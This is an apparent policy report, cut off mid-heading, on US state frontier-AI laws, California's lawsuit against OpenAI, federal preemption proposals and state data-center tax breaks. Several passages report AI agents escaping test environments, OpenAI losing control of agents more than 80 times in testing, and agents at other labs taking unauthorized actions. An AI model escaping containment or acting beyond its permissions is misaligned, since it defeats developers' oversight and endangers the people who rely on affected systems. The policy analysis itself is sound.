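The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. A promise to pause is the most demanding commitment a safety framework can contain, and it is enforceable under SB 53 only while it remains in the framework.

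The law's incentive to promise less might have contributed to the retreat, but competition between developers could explain it equally well.

OpenAI tightened its practices after the July hack. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It's hard to credit SB 53 with these changes, because the hack alone would have given OpenAI strong reasons to make them.

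The law also gives the state no routine way to check whether a company is doing what it promised. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

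Outside investigators can fill some of this gap, but only on terms the company accepts. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the July hack. It limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. Illinois's mandatory audits should provide a better test from 2028.

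### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July hack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and deliberately removed or omitted the safeguards it uses in public products. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and told the public that its testing was strictly controlled while failing to follow its own internal policies.

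OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. On this account, California learned the larger number by investigating the company, which suggests that SB 53's reporting rules were not giving the state complete information.

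The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. (A business practice can be "unlawful" because it violates some other statute, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.)

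Bonta's choice of laws makes sense given the remedies he wants. SB 53 would let him seek fines, but he is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up related profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. But an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

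OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the hack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office.

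The point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorized actions by their agents. But it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

The lawsuit suggests that a state's power over AI developers does not depend mainly on its frontier-model law. Attorneys general in other states have also acted:

- Florida, which has no such law, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.
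- At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users.
- A coalition of attorneys general demanded answers about the July hack, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Before SB 53 took effect, California had also used its older authority over charitable assets. OpenAI had to settle the state's concerns about those assets when it restructured in 2025. Attorney General Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

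Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says the defendants "must be stopped" and asks for a court order.

General laws have the advantage of applying to a company regardless of how much computing it uses or what it promises in its safety framework. But lawsuits are slow, hard to predict, and tend to come only after an incident. A judge also has to decide what counts as adequate safety without a technical standard from the legislature.

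### Has any state law slowed development?

A state law could delay a model without any official ordering a delay. A company might hold a model back because releasing it would violate the company's own framework, and therefore SB 53, but never mention the law.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

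There is no public evidence that state law influenced the decision. OpenAI's explanation is plausible without that influence, because releasing a badly behaved model about three months after the Hugging Face hack would have been risky for the business. But California was also investigating the company. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, within days of the news about the model, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The investigation could have made OpenAI more cautious, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

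OpenAI again appears to have acted on its own initiative in July, when it paused a different unreleased model that had escaped a test environment. So safety concerns have delayed models, but the known delays look like company decisions.

The legislators behind the state laws seem to recognize how little they can require of AI developers. In early September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They would have had less reason to ask if their laws let the states order a slowdown.

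Bonta's lawsuit is more likely to slow development than anything in SB 53. If the court ordered OpenAI to stop testing highly capable models until it had better containment, the company might have to postpone training or release. The court could instead order only modest changes, many of which OpenAI says it has already made.

### What the laws cost, and why developers accept them

No developer appears to have published an estimate of what it costs to comply with SB 53, but the cost is probably low for the companies with the heaviest duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures. Developers that already had frameworks and safety reports mainly needed lawyers, some additional documents and a system for reporting incidents.

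Suppose compliance takes 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, which seems generous. This would cost $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with $10 billion. If a licensing system delayed the larger company's new model, and the delay cost it just 1% of annual revenue, it would lose $100 million, ten times the cost of compliance. A company could therefore easily tolerate disclosure rules and still fight hard against any rule that could delay a release.

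Developers' positions broadly fit this pattern, although not all of them welcomed SB 53. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI and Meta later lobbied against SB 53 too, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, while Anthropic endorsed it. This opposition doesn't prove that SB 53 was expensive to comply with, since a company may resist a cheap law because it expects the legislature to add requirements later.

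OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the July hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On August 22, 2026, it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to a blog post by Goryachev (2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*), OpenAI wanted the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity.

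Developers may accept these laws because complying with them costs little. This explanation fits the existing duties well, but it does not explain why OpenAI would ask for more. Monitoring during training could cost much more than publishing a framework, depending on how California wrote the rule.

Another explanation is that developers prefer such laws to something worse. By late August, OpenAI faced angry state legislators and demands from attorneys general, and Wiener was saying that SB 1047 would have covered the July hack. A moderate amendment to SB 53 could have seemed better than mandatory shutdown powers or a series of lawsuits. OpenAI may also have expected to pay for better monitoring anyway, in which case a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors. The hack may also have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that the law was too weak.

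The industry probably tolerates SB 53 as it stands mostly because the law costs it little, but the threat of something worse better explains the timing of OpenAI's request. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI supports a specific amendment that could delay one of its own models.

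## Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress can override the state frontier laws by statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The president cannot override them alone. President Trump has instead pressured states through lawsuits and federal money, with little visible effect on the frontier laws so far.

Most of the federal proposals would set a *ceiling*, which forbids stricter state rules, rather than a *floor*, a national minimum that states may exceed. A ceiling could still restrain developers more than the state laws do if Congress combined it with strict federal rules, so the effect of each proposal depends on the federal rules it includes.

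### What the executive order of December 2025 does

Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, 2025. This executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and complains that the states are creating 50 different regulatory regimes. It gives federal officials several tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
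- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that the task force should challenge.
- Commerce must deny states on that list some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Other agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
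- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- Trump's advisers must draft legislation for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws. Their draft may not touch otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most aspects of data centers, or on how state governments buy and use AI.

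The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The memo did not change developers' obligations under California law. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, compares the federal effort to override state AI laws through litigation and executive coordination with the statute Congress used to override state airline laws. The Justice Department has to sue and win to displace a state law through litigation.

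The FCC's task is the most relevant to the frontier laws, which mainly require reporting and disclosure. But the FCC can preempt state law only where Congress has given it authority, and its main statute covers communication by wire and radio, which does not obviously include training an AI model. Under the order, the FCC's time limit also starts only once Commerce publishes its list.

### Would the order's legal theories defeat a frontier law?

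The order suggests three grounds for lawsuits: that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful. The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, calls the theories behind this strategy "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application."

**Interstate commerce.** The order objects that state laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The frontier laws do have effects far outside California, New York and Illinois, because a developer usually builds one model for the whole country. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that practical effects in other states make a law almost automatically invalid. The case concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. California imports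 almost all of its pork, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

The Justice Department could instead argue that the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Four justices in *Ross* would have let the pork producers continue with such a claim, so the argument isn't hopeless. But the burden must be large, and SB 53's looks small even on the generous cost estimate above. The argument would be much stronger against a state whose law delayed a model's release nationwide, or against two states with incompatible requirements.

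Existing federal law would override the frontier laws only if they conflicted with a federal rule or intruded on a field that federal law already occupies. When Trump signed the order, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. The argument about truthful outputs doesn't apply to these laws either, because they don't tell developers what their models should say.

**Free speech.** Manatt expects the task force to consider arguing that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. Courts are usually more tolerant of laws that require plain facts about a product than of laws that require opinions. SB 53 requires facts, such as a model's release date, but also assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve judgment. This may be the best constitutional argument against SB 53, though it would threaten particular disclosures more than the whole law.

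In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a related California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

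The broadband condition applies to federal money from a program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. It would have to stay within the limits on funding conditions that Vladeck described to the Senate.

The order's biggest problem is that the 2021 statute contains no clear condition under which states could lose broadband money over their AI laws. Congress considered linking the two in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99–1.

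The administration has a stronger argument that its condition relates to the purpose of the money. The order directs Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the applications that rely on them. The connection is weak, but a court might accept it. States would also struggle to prove coercion. In the 2012 Medicaid case, a state that refused to expand the program risked losing more than 10% of its entire budget, while under the order a state risks only the broadband money left over after it has paid for its networks.

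A threat to withhold broadband money can work even if it is unlawful. A state legislature that wants the money this year may drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court, especially if the bill has few committed supporters. California has less reason to give in, since it has a large budget and has already passed its law.

### What happened in Colorado

The clearest use of the task force so far concerned a Colorado law on AI discrimination. SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

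xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that Colorado was forcing developers to build the state's views into their products. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. It said that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because companies had to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex but could discriminate to advance "diversity." The law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, wrote that this seemed to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

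Three days later, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law without ruling it unconstitutional. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the suspension because the legislature was already rewriting the law, according to LexBlog.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and gives those people certain rights. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. The new law drops both the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The Electronic Privacy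 Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite may leave the court little or nothing to decide.

Trump was only partly responsible for this change. Governor Polis had invited changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order. Polis also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The lawsuit probably strengthened the case for dropping the diversity provision and made it harder to let the old law take effect in June. But Polis wanted a weaker law anyway, so the episode is weak evidence of how a state would respond if its leaders wanted to keep their law.

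It is even weaker evidence of whether Washington can override the frontier laws. Those laws do not regulate discrimination, so the Justice Department has no similar equal protection claim against them. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

### From a bare moratorium to federal safety rules

Congress does not face most of these legal obstacles, because a valid federal statute would override the state laws directly, but passing one is politically difficult. Ordinary bills usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Republican majority needed at least seven Democratic votes in 2025 and 2026.

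**The ten-year moratorium.** Republicans first tried to pass preemption in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In May 2025, the House passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. As Bullock recounts, senators renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," cut it to five years, added exceptions and applied it only to states that accepted new broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

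The moratorium would have blocked nearly every state law specific to AI, including laws on uses that nobody had invented yet, without setting federal rules in their place. Bullock contrasts it with the Airline Deregulation Act, which also deregulated but left most state aviation laws in place. According to EPIC, 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium.

**The defense bill.** On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. When Bullock wrote about the attempt a few days later, they had not published their text, but Bullock thought it might resemble the moratorium. The final bill left preemption out, and Trump turned to the executive order.

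**The White House framework.** On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations that the order had called for. In the four-page framework, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reported. It said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to PBS News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, and should not penalize developers when others use their products unlawfully. States could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and could decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI.

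The framework would therefore have limited how strict the frontier laws could be, and it offered little to replace them. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists the framework's seven subjects, which include child protection, intellectual property, free speech and workforce development, but not catastrophic risk. The White House also urged Congress not to create new federal rule-making bodies for AI, according to CFO Dive.

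The phrase "undue burdens" would also have caused trouble because, as Just Security notes, it comes from the case law on interstate commerce and has no established meaning in preemption law. Developers and states might have spent years in court finding out which laws had survived.

On the day the framework appeared, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal Trump's December order, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

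The next proposal offered much more in exchange. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

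In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft also provided for outside auditors and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

AI safety groups attacked the draft because it still set a ceiling. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

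### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower and stricter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would do several things that the state laws do not:

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- The heavier duties would depend mainly on spending. A company would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. This would catch heavy-spending startups that the states' revenue threshold misses.
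- Developers would have to report stolen model weights and losses of control even if nobody was hurt, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). OpenAI might well have had to report the July hack under this definition.
- The very largest developers would hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, as well as whether they follow their own frameworks. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

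The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed auditor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then issue a provisional order. The Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip that step if the danger was too urgent.

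The provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it only after a new finding of danger. A company could challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, D.C. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

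No state frontier law grants a comparable power. But a cabinet member would hold the federal power, so an administration that wanted faster development could choose not to use it.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. The ban would be narrow, but it would cover most of what the three state laws address. It has no expiry date, whereas the ban in the June draft would have lasted three years.

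The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 is already in force, so its obligations are not new. But under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, and its sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as the targets. A court would probably side with the sponsors, though Congress could easily avoid the dispute by clarifying the text.

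States would keep some important powers. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive company reports and sue for federal penalties. But if the US Attorney General sued first, states could not sue the same company over the same violations while that case continued. In theory, a friendly administration could protect a developer by filing a weak case.

Laws that do not target AI developers would also survive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July hack could probably continue because it relies on general state laws.

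The bill may even leave room for tougher state rules than the ones it displaces. It would probably block a state licensing system, because it bars states from requiring outside approval before a release. But a law like SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill's wording might therefore let a state ban a model but not require a safety report on it. A court might still find that such a ban conflicts with the federal system.

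Several critics of the June draft preferred this version. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Trahan's office. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also praised the bill, but wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The gap before then is serious because Commerce would have 180 days just to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

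The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

### The Senate negotiations

By September, Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating their own Senate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court.

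The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, making the federal rules a ceiling. The senators had not published text showing how far it reached, and they were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should test the models. By late September, Congress looked unlikely to pass any major AI bill before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). Revisions proposed in November would keep stricter state laws in force, making the federal rules a floor.

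| Proposal | Ceiling or floor? | What it offers in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May–July 2025 | Ceiling on almost all AI-specific state laws for ten years, later five | No federal safety rules; later versions offered broadband money |
| Defense bill, November 2025 | Probably a ceiling; text unpublished at the time | Unclear |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ceiling on state rules for AI development | Federal laws on other subjects, such as child protection; no new regulator |
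| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling on laws about model development for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and money for federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Stricter federal rules in those areas, plus emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Ceiling; exact reach unpublished | Duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
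| Revisions, November 2026 | Floor | Federal rules alongside stricter state laws |

### The case for preemption

Trump argues in his order that companies, especially startups, will struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. This is a weak objection to the three current frontier laws, which are nearly identical and exempt companies with little revenue from the heaviest duties.

The objection becomes much stronger if states gain the power to delay models. If ten states each independently delayed 5% of releases, about 40% of releases would be delayed in at least one state. A company could sometimes release the model everywhere else, but a state restriction on training would delay it for customers nationwide.

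This also raises a question of democratic fairness, because people in Ohio use models that California regulates but can't vote for California's legislators. Even Bullock, who is skeptical of most preemption proposals so far, would ideally have Washington take the lead on frontier development. The federal government also has an advantage in judging some of the most serious risks, because it holds classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

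Trump's order also says that the US is "in a race with adversaries" and that its companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. The White House said in March that conflicting state laws would undermine the country's ability to lead the global AI race. If a small lead over China had great military or economic value, even a modest delay could matter a great deal. However, no state law is known to have delayed a frontier model. The race argument may justify stopping a future state licensing system, but it gives little reason to remove a duty to publish a safety framework.

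Bullock sees some merit in acting early, because bad rules can be hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them. But a federal ceiling can also be hard to remove for the same reason, particularly if it has no expiry date.

### The case against preemption

The best argument against preemption is that Congress may remove the state laws and not replace them. If the ten-year moratorium had passed in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass their own laws. No comparable federal law is in force yet. Democratic congressman Don Beyer, a sponsor of the bill to repeal Trump's order, said states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development."

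This argument applies fully to the moratorium and the March framework. It applies much less to the FRONTIER Act, which would impose stricter duties than the state laws do, but Congress would also have to keep those duties up to date. If Commerce wrote weak rules or Congress ignored a new danger, the states could not impose stricter rules of their own in the areas that the ceiling covered.

Congress can also learn from the states' experiments, and the federal bills already borrow heavily from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely followed the state laws' definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk. Both House bills also included outside audits, which Illinois was the first state to require of frontier developers.

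So far, though, Congress has drawn more on the wording of state laws than on their results, because California's first incident summary and Illinois's first audits are still to come. A federal ceiling on state rules passed now would end some of these laws before anyone knew their results.

According to Bullock, Washington usually settled its own policy on electricity, aviation and other technologies before displacing specific kinds of state law that got in the way. On this view, Congress should preempt state laws only where it has put working federal rules in place, and should revisit preemption as the technology changes.

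On current evidence, the best approach seems to be keeping the state laws until federal rules take effect. The state laws cost developers little, so there is no urgent need to remove them sooner. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act on those terms, people worried about catastrophic risk would have good reason to accept it, because the federal government would gain the power to stop a dangerous model, while the state duties being given up are mostly paperwork. The main drawback would come later, if an administration lost interest in enforcement and the states could no longer respond with new rules.

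### Where matters stand after the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith predicts that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

A bare moratorium looks very unlikely. A Republican Senate rejected one 99–1, and Democratic leaders have even less reason to schedule a vote. Democrats will not be able to write the rules alone, because Trump can veto their bills and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress would face the same obstacle in repealing the December 2025 order.

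Any federal law will therefore probably need support from both parties. One possible deal would give Trump a single national standard and Democrats enforceable safety rules. The parties would still have to agree on whether states could go further, a question that also divided supporters and critics of the June draft.

If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then, the New York and Illinois frontier laws will be in force.

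## In what ways do US states speed AI up?

US states speed AI up mainly by exempting data centers from sales tax. Some also relax their rules for companies testing AI products, limit their own power to restrict computing, or pay for computers that researchers can use. In 2026, however, several states cut back the tax breaks, and New York paused permits for large data centers. Limits on construction could eventually slow frontier AI more than the frontier-model laws do, although most supporters of these limits worry about electricity bills, water and noise.

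### How the tax breaks work

AI developers train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of servers. Operators typically replace the servers about every five years, so a sales tax would apply again with each replacement.

The Texas Tribune (2026) counts 37 states that offer data centers tax exemptions, mostly from sales tax. Texas normally charges 6.25%, so a company that buys $1 billion of servers and cooling equipment there saves $62.5 million. To qualify, the owner of a data center larger than 100,000 square feet must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay at least 120% of the area's median salary. Texas also exempts the electricity that data centers use, as only a minority of states do, according to Warner and Thornton (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight.

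The Texas exemption cost $5.4 million in 2015 and will cost at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In 2025 the state forecast a loss of $3.2 billion over two years, but officials told a Senate hearing in July 2026 that the next estimate would be "significantly higher". Companies get the savings immediately and have five years to meet the conditions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported from the hearing that the state had audited only 20 of its 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach, all of which must repay the tax.

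Virginia, the largest data center market in the country, gives up even more tax revenue. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the exemption's value at $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025, up from $1.29 billion a year earlier. Operators reported investing $48.6 billion that year and adding 1,610 jobs. That is about $1.2 million in forgone tax per new job, although the investment also supported existing jobs and construction. The operators supplied these figures, and the state did not check them.

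Nobody can calculate the national cost because at least 14 states do not disclose their losses, according to a report by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, cited by Fortune (2026).

### Do the tax breaks pay for themselves?

The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that data center investment brings in about $1.70 of state and local tax for every dollar of tax forgone. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the state legislature's auditor, JLARC, found a return of only 48 cents. The estimates differ partly because JLARC's figure covers only state revenue. In the department's model, about two-thirds of the revenue goes to local governments, which tax the buildings and equipment. A county can therefore gain revenue from an exemption even when the state loses money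 on it.

The higher estimate also depends on how many data centers would have come to Virginia anyway. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption. By the department's figures, if that share was below about 75%, Virginia and its local governments would have collected more by charging the tax.

The 90% estimate may well be too high for the current boom. Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the left-leaning group Every Texan, argues that companies care much more about land and energy than about tax. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, counters that repeal would threaten Texas's lead in data centers. The National Taxpayers Union regards these exemptions as normal tax treatment of business equipment rather than subsidies.

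The exemptions make computing cheaper, but they probably speed up AI less than their cost suggests, because much of the competition only moves data centers from one state to another. JLARC's 90% is the share of investment that would not have come *to Virginia* without the exemption, and much of it would presumably have gone to other states. Because 37 states offer similar deals, their advantages partly cancel out, leaving a discount that companies can get in most of the country.

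Sales tax exemptions speed AI up, but only modestly. A company with a fixed budget can buy about 6% more equipment if it pays no sales tax. Reported data center investment in Virginia grew by 52% in the 2025 fiscal year, and at that pace, growing by 6% takes about seven weeks.

### Sandboxes and the right to compute

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under state supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign sandbox agreements with companies. An agreement can reduce fines or give a company time to fix a violation before the state penalizes it. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions.

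Texas created a larger program in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. An approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, and the state cannot punish it for breaking a rule waived under the program. The company must report quarterly on the system's performance and risks. Texas cannot waive the act's own bans, which include building AI systems to encourage self-harm or crime.

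Sandboxes speed up the use of AI in regulated fields such as medicine. They do little to speed up training frontier models, because no state requires a license for it and states have hardly any rules to waive.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects computing more broadly. Any state or local restriction on the private use of computers for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. This resembles the test courts apply to limits on fundamental rights, and few laws pass it. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar protections.

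Montana's act is weaker than it sounds. It counts stopping nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, so a town could still act against noise. It also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could override it with a frontier-model law. For now, the act mainly gives companies an argument in court against state agencies and local governments.

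### Public computing projects

California and New York also want to supply computing power. California's planned cluster, CalCompute, would support research on safe and equitable AI. The planning group's report is due by January 1, 2027. SB 53 provides no money for CalCompute, and even the planning depends on a separate appropriation, so the cluster is not yet speeding up AI development.

New York's Empire AI is much further along. Governor Kathy Hochul launched this consortium of universities and research institutes in 2024, and it has more than $500 million in public and private commitments. Its computing center is at the University at Buffalo, and researchers have used its first machine since 2024.

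Empire AI can make a large difference to academics who could not otherwise afford the computing. It matters much less to frontier AI development, since its total funding is about 1% of what data center operators invested in Virginia in one year.

### The backlash against data centers

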